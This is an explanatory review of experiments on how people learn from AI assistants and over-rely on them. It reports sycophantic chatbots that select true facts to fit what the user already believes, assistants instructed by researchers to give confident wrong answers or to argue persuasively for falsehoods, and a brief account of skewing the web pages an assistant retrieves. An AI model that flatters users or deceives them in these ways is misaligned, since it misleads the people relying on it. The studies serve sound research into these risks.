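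Two later experiments found similar behavior, though neither repeated this test. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people using ChatGPT to learn about nutrition began with narrower and more personal questions than people using Google, who tended to start with a general overview. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching for live events. People who had only a chat box asked for what they already thought was available, and their results reflected those beliefs. Adding chat to an ordinary menu of event types avoided most of this problem, which suggests that it comes more from not seeing the other options than from using chat.

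### An assistant that agrees with the user

A sycophantic assistant can choose which true statements to include based on what the user already believes. Suppose two people ask about the ten studies, which are evenly divided between positive and negative results. One thinks the treatment has a 60% chance of working, the other thinks 40%, and both reveal which way they lean. The assistant accurately describes three positive studies to the first person and three negative ones to the second. If both assume they saw a random sample, the first person's estimate rises to 92% and the second's falls to 8%.

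*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of drift. The simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, yet a sycophantic chatbot can still make this user very confident of something false. The effect persisted when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and also when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. Knowing that an assistant may be biased is much less useful than knowing its exact rule, which allowed the second reader in the ten-study example to reach 59%. The simulation shows that the drift is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

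Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment, closer to real use, with 223 people. They built a chatbot that took the user's side by giving it only neutral and favourable documents and instructing it to lean that way. The bias in people's queries was 43% with this chatbot, compared with 16% with a neutral one. On a six-point scale, the attitudes of people who used the agreeable chatbot moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, while the neutral group's did not move on average, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, although they did notice when a third version argued against them.

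### Summaries that drop the conditions

A summary of a single study can also be selective, if it keeps the result and omits the conditions that limit it. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

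In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers or limits on who it applied to, changed the result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did. In the last column, the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

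| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation may be too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly.

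Doctors' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research, did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles they described. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the doctors' summaries. But these doctors were writing for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers may exaggerate more.

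Some of the changes the study counted are harmless. One summary changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats to the claim that it "does not significantly increase" them, and few readers would draw a different conclusion. The study also didn't check whether other research justified the broader claims. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

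A summary may also give less weight to the parts of a text where authors put their caveats. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models' summaries of news interviews and product reviews matched the beginning of the text slightly better than the middle or end, with average similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.86 compared with 0.82 to 0.84.

### Pages written for assistants to find

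An assistant with no bias of its own will still give a one-sided answer if someone has skewed the pages it can find. The journalist whose invented hot-dog-eating title reached Google's answers had chosen a subject nobody else had written about, so no other page contradicted him. His case is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could get an invented claim about a well-known drug into an assistant's answers.

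A company can use this method without inventing anything. Suppose a manufacturer has one positive trial and describes it accurately on three websites. One positive study should raise a reader's confidence that the product works from 50% to 67%. A reader who mistakes the three links for three separate studies would reach 89%.

### Does asking for the other side help?

People also get one-sided selections of facts from ordinary search and human advisers. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, people using the search engine asked balanced questions but clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. However, a page of search results still shows users the headlines of the articles they ignore. A salesperson also picks which facts to mention, but customers know what the salesperson wants and can take that into account.

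An assistant has an advantage because it can present the opposing case in seconds. Courts also rely on hearing both sides. Yudkowsky says each piece of evidence helps either the prosecution or the defence, so the two sides together should bring out all of it. He thinks this works almost as well as one honest investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less well when there are many.

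The experiments give only limited support to this remedy. The version of Sharma and colleagues' chatbot that argued against the user reduced the lead of favourable arguments over opposing ones in essays from 35% to 16%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It did not make people's questions or attitudes significantly less one-sided. However, these people had not asked for the opposing case, and someone who asks may be more willing to listen.

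Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches helped only a little. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader results worked better, and people then updated their beliefs more. This fits their finding that few people search one-sidedly on purpose.

Hearing both sides can also mislead a user. If seven of the ten studies were positive and three negative, the full record would justify 94% confidence that the treatment works. A user who asked for three studies on each side would see an even split and stay at 50%. Asking how many studies exist and how many found each result is more useful. The assistant may miss some studies, but for many medical treatments it could look for a systematic review, in which researchers have searched for all the studies and counted the results.

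## Do people notice when the assistant is wrong, and what helps them?

An assistant's errors do little damage if users catch them. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting wrong answers and seeing who accepts them.

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about YouTube videos, and collected 8,253 answers. The questions came in three rounds, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each was about a detail in one video, such as the share of the museum's rooms that have security cameras (75%). One group had only the videos. A second group also had an assistant, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed them. For a third group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave wrong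 answers in the last.

The table shows accuracy on the longer videos, which ran for one to five minutes. Some figures are calculated from the differences Møller and colleagues report.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | about 20% |

For people who skipped the relevant part, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 35 percentage points on long videos and 27 on short ones. With the deceptive assistant, their accuracy was about 20% on both. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none, with only a small drop among those who had not watched the relevant part.

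The figures in the right-hand column aren't directly comparable, because people chose whether to watch. On long videos, people with only the videos skipped the relevant part for 28% of their answers, perhaps because they thought they knew the answer, while those with the helpful assistant skipped it for about 60%. Weighting the two columns by how often people watched gives a fairer comparison, with overall accuracy of roughly 76% with videos only, 88% with the helpful assistant and 40% with the deceptive one. If users' accuracy rises linearly with the assistant's, they would do as well with an assistant that is right about 70% of the time as with the videos alone.

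Some people seemed to notice the change. In the last round, people working with short videos asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of answers with the deceptive assistant and 8% with the helpful one. For long videos, the shares were 14% and 10%. The helpful assistant also saved people 15% of their time on short videos in that round, while the deceptive one saved them none. But for 51% of answers on long videos, people asked the deceptive assistant and never opened the video, although it was on the same screen and lasted less than five minutes.

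Møller and colleagues stress that two helpful rounds had built trust before the assistant turned deceptive. People whose assistant was helpful throughout also came to rely on it more. On long videos, the share of answers they took straight from it rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third.

A 2025 experiment by Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues found a similar pattern when people researched consumer products. According to Møller and colleagues, people using a search tool built on a language model finished faster than people using an ordinary search engine. They were about as accurate when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

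### Who checks, and when

Users of real assistants can usually check an answer with a search engine. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether this protects them from wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer to each, with a button for a Google search below it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths. The chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the right answer was the Champawat tigress. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

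Most people (87%) opened another page or asked the chatbot a further question at least once. But they tended to check everything or nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. The best predictors of checking were a person's habits and how much they trusted chatbots in general.

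Trust also made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept either kind of answer. In the formula for net knowledge gain, each attitude moves *r* and *w* in the same direction, so neither helps someone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Knowledge of how chatbots work was more useful. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but they were more accurate when it was wrong. People who felt they knew the topic of the question did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because the wrong answers sounded familiar too.

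Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. The choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answers they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A 2001 study found this in bottlenose dolphins, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources call the elephants the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news articles.

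People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. But their analysis also found that the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual, so the people who use several tools may just be better at this kind of task.

### A friendly tone

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further, but otherwise gave the same answers as the neutral one. People were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came from the warm chatbot, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

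Warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right. In both cases it roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree, though the result was statistically significant for wrong answers (*p* = 0.03) and narrowly missed significance for right ones (*p* = 0.057). The experiment therefore suggests that a friendly tone makes people agree more in general, and gives little reason to think the effect is larger for errors.

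Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. There were four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

### Why links are a weak safeguard

A citation protects users only if they open it or can judge the source from its address. Yazan and colleagues told their chatbot to always link to its sources, and made sure that the links in its first answers worked. People opened an average of 1.7 ordinary web pages per question, but the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the pages they visited, or about 20 visits over 1,194 answers. The search button probably drew some clicks away from the links, but people who wanted to check an answer preferred to run their own search.

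Links can still affect people who never open them. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested this in 2025 with a representative sample of Americans. According to Møller and colleagues, the participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search, but trusted it significantly more when it included links and citations, even wrong or invented ones.

If so, a citation is weakest as a safeguard when the answer is false, which is when users most need one. It should make them more willing to accept true answers, which is useful, but also false ones. Users who open the link can also find a page that repeats the error, or one that doesn't contain the claim, as the audits of AI Overviews found.

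### Learning from an assistant's record

Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first two, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those in the second did not.

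The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question:

| Assistant's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students found an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as persuasive as one that had been right four times. They did notice some difference, rating how often the assistant was wrong at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it had always been wrong and 3.0 when it had always been right, but this did not affect what they did on the fifth question.

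The fifth question was the one each student had been least sure of, so changing their mind was easy. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, so the comparison no longer depended on two separate experiments.

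With feedback, 21% of the students gave up their right answer if the assistant had always been wrong before, and 67% did if it had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Feedback gives people limited protection because it teaches them how often an assistant has been right but doesn't show them which of its next answers is wrong. Students who had seen proof that four answers were right were more likely to accept a false fifth answer than students who had seen no proof (67% against 38%). People who use an accurate assistant that occasionally makes a mistake are in much the same position.

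Feedback is also rare outside experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't already know, and that advice on money, diet or careers can take years to show results, which may have several causes. Trust also seemed high from the start, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

### What people can recognise for themselves

The assistant sometimes argued for the truth and sometimes for a falsehood, so the experiments come close to measuring *r* and *w* directly. On the fifth question of the first experiment, students switched to a right answer 76% of the time and to a wrong one 82% of the time. They were unsure of these questions to begin with. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards, so it did not help them tell truth from falsehood.

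Participants did better when they started with a firm opinion. The first conversation in each of the first two experiments was about a question they had answered very confidently. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 84% accepted its answer when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, there was a similar gap over the first four questions among students who had no feedback (81% and 48%), though not in the first conversation alone.

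For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues used paid participants, and some of the advisers were other people while the rest were GPT-5. On the last question, about which people were again very sure, the results were:

| Adviser | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

People were about twice as likely to accept a human adviser's claim when it was true as when it was false, but only 1.2 times as likely with GPT-5. This difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because people who know little physics find it hard to defend a false answer, while GPT-5 can argue fluently for either side.

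In the third experiment, some students saw only a line from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer as correct. On the last question, this line changed the minds of 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Giving users an explanation can therefore make them more likely to accept an error.

### How real errors differ from planted ones

Planted errors sound like real hallucinations, which are often just as specific and confident. Møller and colleagues told their deceptive assistant to change numbers, names and dates, refer to real moments in the video, and never hedge. Their example of a good wrong answer cites the time at which a reporter supposedly counts 1,200 protesters, when the correct number is 500.

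Errors are also much rarer in everyday use than in these experiments. The deceptive assistant was wrong about 90% of the time, and Jones and colleagues' worst one was always wrong. Users have far more chances to become suspicious of assistants like these than of one that is wrong once in fifty answers. In this respect, the experiments may make people look more alert than they usually are.

In other respects, the planted errors were harder to catch than real ones. Møller and colleagues told the assistant to stick to any false claim it had made, so users could not expose the error by asking again, as they often can with a real model. Jones and colleagues told theirs to be as persuasive as possible, whereas an assistant that makes a real mistake has no such instruction and may back down when the user objects.

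Checking a source also works better on some errors than on others. The video always contained the right answer, so anyone who watched it could correct the assistant. Outside an experiment, an error may come from a web page that the user then finds when checking. The errors used by Yazan and colleagues are closer to this kind. They generated the wrong answers by asking GPT-4.1 repeatedly until it made the mistake. They had first planned to take all their questions from a public collection of chatbot failures, but newer models answered most of those correctly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that a quick search doesn't settle.

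*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes made by an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind rather than planted errors, so its results are the best guide to how people respond to ordinary failures. But its participants knew their job was to look for errors, which most users of an assistant are not doing.

None of these experiments measures how often people end up misled in daily life, which also depends on how often assistants are wrong.

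### Warnings and expressions of doubt

A good remedy would make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. A general warning is unlikely to do this because it applies equally to every answer. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who doubted the chatbot's ability accepted fewer of its errors but also fewer of its right answers, which suggests that a warning would have the same effect if people took it seriously. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, users who become equally suspicious of every answer will usually lose more than they gain.

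Warnings don't solve the problem. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, but about nine in ten still switched to its answer when they had no feedback. Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the fact-checker could be wrong or its evidence misleading, but some versions of it still misled them. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

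Expressing doubt about a particular answer is more promising, because the doubt can be stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judged a model's answers more accurately when its wording matched its internal confidence, although their own answers did not improve. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which suggests that doubt may work better in words than as a number. People in that experiment answered medical questions with a chatbot and could look things up. Yazan and colleagues report that web searches reduced blind agreement, but that people were still less accurate overall than those without AI.

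A confidence score did not prevent overreliance in Jain and colleagues' experiments. They focused on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, and they told participants that even 65% was "low". Yet when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with this score made more mistakes than people without help. The score was fairly well calibrated, so misleading scores do not explain these mistakes.

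Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer would give readers the same kind of signal. It could direct their attention to one date in a long paragraph, which a warning about the whole answer can't do. But it would miss any error the model made with high confidence, and readers might assume the unmarked sentences had been verified.

### Answering first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance, presumably because people had to think about the question and had their own answer to compare with the advice.

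Answering a question yourself first is not enough when the assistant can argue back. All of Jones and colleagues' participants answered every question and rated their confidence before they talked to the assistant. In the third experiment, they had been right and were almost certain of it, yet 42% of those who had a conversation changed their answer. No group skipped answering first, so the experiment can't show how many more would have changed their answer without that step. Participants also answered all 30 questions in one sitting, which may be less effective than writing down an answer and a reason just before reading the assistant's reply.

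Answering first can also make people cling to their own mistakes. They would then accept fewer of the assistant's errors, but also fewer of its corrections.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also show what it found and leave the conclusion to the user. Jain and colleagues tested this by asking people to classify sentences from Gemini's answers to users as accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

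Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences it was least sure of, its accuracy was 60.5%, and people working alone did better. The researchers then showed separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, different parts of its output for such sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
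|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no reliable change) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% correct | Worse |
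| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Quotations and search results helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict led more people to the right answer when there was one, but also led more to the wrong one. These effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

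One explanation is that the quotations were often sound even when the verdict was wrong. The fact-checker might find the right passage but misread it, and a person who saw only the passage could read it correctly. The quotations were also copied word for word from real pages, so this version removed one kind of hallucination. Showing people two opposing cases also avoided overreliance, but apparently only because it had little effect on them.

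The advantage of quotations is not firmly established. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, to 73.3% (*p* = 0.023). Even if none of the nine worked, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. They also cite a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which retrieved passages did not lead to overreliance, which makes the finding more believable.

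They repeated the test with 264 people and combined the majority's judgments on the uncertain sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest. Accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the unaided group had worked earlier, and the pool of participants was getting better with practice. When the researchers tested unaided people again later, the same combination reached 90.3%, so practice could explain part of the gain.

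By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer made a reliable difference. The full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate overall. The evidence therefore seems most useful to people who still struggle to find it themselves.

That describes many users of assistants, but they would also have to read the quotations and reach a judgment themselves. Jain and colleagues paid people to do this. Someone who asks an assistant for a quick answer may not read the quotations, just as few of Yazan and colleagues' participants opened the chatbot's links.

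## Do people know more after consulting an assistant?

Studies that plant errors in an assistant's answers show how people treat a wrong answer, but not whether people end up knowing more overall, because the researchers decide how often the assistant is wrong. To measure the overall effect, researchers have to let the assistant answer as it normally would and then test what its users know. Trials of this kind suggest that people know more after using a chatbot than they would with no help, but results differ on whether an ordinary web search would have taught them more.

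### Political facts

One of the larger trials comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 2,858 people recruited in the UK. In the main one, 1,147 people rated their agreement with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, on a seven-point scale. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again immediately afterwards. Ratings on the other two topics show how much people's answers would have changed without the research.

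Research helped people tell true statements from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false statements widened more on topics they had researched than on other topics, by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The average gap was 0.67 on that scale, or about one point of agreement, so research added very roughly 0.4 points out of seven. People with a chatbot gained 0.02 more than people with a search engine, a difference that could easily be chance. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes instead of 19.8.

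The evidence that the two methods are equivalent is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. They then claim support for equivalence because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.09 to 0.13, contains this range. The usual test instead requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a chatbot gain that is smaller than the search gain by a third of the average effect, or larger by half of it.

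The second experiment, with 1,711 people, tested GPT-4o with instructions either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side picked at random. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how well people separated true from false, compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.12). This is reassuring about average knowledge, but opposite effects could cancel out in the average. A flattering chatbot would make people more sure of their beliefs whether or not they were right, and one that argues for a random side would push some people towards the truth and others away from it.

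In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They compared people who used ChatGPT with people who used Google and a third group that had no internet resources. ChatGPT users learned more than the third group and mostly about as much as Google users, but they understood the material they had researched better than Google users did.

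The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That seems fair for the four topics in the trial. All four had been in the news for years, so the chatbots' training text would have covered them well. The trial did not include chatbots that search the web, and it provides little evidence about questions on same-day news, or about questions that contain a mistake, for which Suzgun and colleagues found much higher error rates.

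### With the tool open, and a week later

A test taken while the assistant is still open measures what people can find out, which may be more than they will remember. Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured both in *BallotBot*. In October 2024 they enrolled 1,463 Californians who were about to vote on ballot measures such as a higher minimum wage and wider powers to control rents. Half received the relevant part of the official voter guide, and the other half received a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, which looked up its answers in the same guide. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about one measure with their source open on the page, and earned 20 cents for each right answer.

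| Questions | Voter guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, answered on the guide's first page or two | 82% correct | 81% correct |
| In-depth, answered further on | 76% correct | 89% correct |

The chatbot cut the error rate on in-depth questions from 24% to 11%, and people answered them about seven seconds faster. On basic questions, it made no difference to accuracy and slowed people down by five or six seconds. A possible explanation is that readers can find an answer on the first page as quickly as a chatbot can, so the chatbot saves effort only when they would have to search further.

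People with the chatbot also made fewer confident errors. On in-depth questions, the measure of overconfidence fell from about 25% to 11%. Ash and colleagues interpret this as people judging their own performance better. But wrong answers fell by almost the same proportion, so people may have made fewer confident errors simply because they made fewer errors overall.

Six days after the first survey, the researchers asked everyone to answer three more questions from the same pool, without the guide or the chatbot. The two groups' average scores no longer differed. Participants also wrote short statements explaining how they planned to vote, and an AI model rated the two groups' statements as similar in quality. Average accuracy was about 12 points lower than the voter-guide group's had been when they could use the guide.

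Twenty percent of participants dropped out before the second test, and everyone could go back to their source in the meantime, though only about one in seven did. The bigger limitation is that no group went without information, so the second test can show that chatbot users remembered as much as guide readers, but not how much either group had learned.

The same pattern is more extreme in programming. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes a 2023 trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions, some with access to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. While they had access, the Codex group outperformed the others by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large effect. On a test without it immediately afterwards, they scored 61.3% and the others 62.9%. A week later, the Codex group was 0.41 standard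 deviations ahead at modifying code, a difference the review calls marginal.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who used GPT-4.5 with students who had Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group performed better but retained less. A chatbot can write the program itself, so a student may finish the exercise without practising the skill. An assistant takes over less of the work when someone looks up a fact, so trials like this one may be a poor guide to how well people remember answers about history or tax.

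Remembering an answer poorly matters less when the person can ask again. Someone filling in a ballot at home can keep a chatbot open, so the 89% is the relevant figure for them. But a person arguing about rent control over dinner has to rely on what they remember.

To measure what people remember, researchers have to delay the test and make sure people don't look up the answers. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compares interactive and static ways of presenting information, gave its quiz after 24 hours because earlier work suggests that a night's delay helps to distinguish retained knowledge from immediate recall. Five questions covered facts that people had seen, and two covered facts they hadn't. For the two on unseen facts, the correct answer was "I have not seen this information before", which discouraged guessing and outside searches.

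### Does a ready-made summary teach less?

A chatbot gives its user a summary, whereas a search leaves the user to collect and combine the facts. The summary could help people learn because it is easier to read, or hinder them because people better remember what they work out themselves, and researchers have found evidence for both.

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested only the effect of reading a text. In spring 2024, they gave 193 Americans about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either a summary by GPT-4o or a blog post by historians at the University of Washington. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia articles and added texts on a series of student protests. In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly right after reading than readers of the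 human-written texts. Telling them that an AI had written the text made no difference, and neither did giving the summary a political slant.

The first experiment favoured the AI in one important way. Karell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five test questions with their answers, and told it to write a summary from which a reader could answer them. They did this to rule out hallucination, so that both texts would contain the same basic facts. But the historians had written their post without seeing the questions. GPT-4o may have given the tested facts more prominence, and a human writer with the same list could have done so too. The result shows that people can learn well from an accurate AI summary, but it doesn't show that they would learn more from a chatbot's summary than from the historians' post if the chatbot hadn't seen the questions either.

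A quiz on facts also can't detect selection bias, so the result for slanted summaries doesn't show what conclusions readers drew.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two professors of marketing, argue that chatbot summaries make knowledge shallower. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary or from ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used the summary reported shallower knowledge, and their advice was shorter and contained fewer facts. This happened even when both groups had received the same core facts, so neither hallucination nor a poor choice of sources can explain the difference. Melumad and Yun suggest that people who follow links learn more deeply because they have to find and combine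 the information themselves.

In an experiment described by infoDOCKET (2025), a news service for librarians, 1,501 people also rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

None of these outcomes tests what people know. The first is their own impression, and people who have just worked through several web pages may feel they have learned more whether or not they have. The advice is better evidence, because someone who has learned fewer facts has fewer to pass on. But people may also write less because they care less. As PsyPost points out, the participants weren't paid according to the quality of their advice, and the topics weren't of great personal importance to them. If reading a summary makes people care less about a subject, they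 could write a short, flat paragraph and still pass a quiz on it. That would matter to the person they were advising, but it wouldn't mean they had learned less.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) looked for the same effect with a newer model and a more direct measure. They preregistered the prediction that chatbot users would learn fewer arguments and reason less well than search engine users. The 194 participants first listed the arguments they knew for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. They then researched it with either a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini or a search engine, and immediately afterwards listed arguments again and explained their own position.

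| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Reasoning, scored from 0 to 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| How much they felt they had learned, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Time spent on research | 8 minutes | 5½ minutes |

Neither prediction held. The chatbot users also didn't feel that they had learned less, which conflicts with Melumad and Yun's finding. However, the users spent almost 50% longer on their research for the same result. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the users may have found the chatbot more engaging, or may just have had to read long replies.

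The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one. Given the reported errors, chatbot users could have learned anywhere from 0.4 fewer arguments to 0.8 more. The topics may also have hidden a difference, since most people have already heard the main arguments about school uniforms. The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before from the number they listed after, but most people didn't bother to repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. Melumad and Yun's advice has a similar problem, because what people write down depends on both their knowledge and their effort.

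*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) had 20 students use both ChatGPT and Google, one to learn how the internet works and the other to learn how the power grid works. Their interactions with ChatGPT seemed richer, but they did not learn more from it than from Google. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### Eight days with one tool

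All of these comparisons of summaries with other sources took a single session. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao followed people for eight days in *Learning by Chatting?*, the nutrition experiment in which ChatGPT users tended to begin with narrow, personal questions. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day learning about a set subtopic, such as how to eat well while travelling. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google and added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview. They all kept a diary and took a test at the end.

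The ChatGPT group scored an average of 11.6 out of 17, and the Google group 12.9. Mittal and colleagues describe this as a trend towards worse learning with ChatGPT (*p* = 0.069). That value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether ChatGPT is worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The reported figures are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 2.9 points in Google's favour to 0.4 points in ChatGPT's.

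The sample was also very small by the end, with only 14 of 40 people finishing in the ChatGPT group and 21 of 40 in the Google group. Some left because the diaries were too much work, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. The trial makes ChatGPT look better than it is if the people who left were those who did badly with it, but could make it look worse if they were the busiest or most capable.

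The individual questions are more informative about what may have gone wrong. One asked people to interpret a nutrition label, and they had also answered it before the study began:

| Correct answers on the nutrition label | Before | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64% | 57% |
| Google | 62% | 95% |

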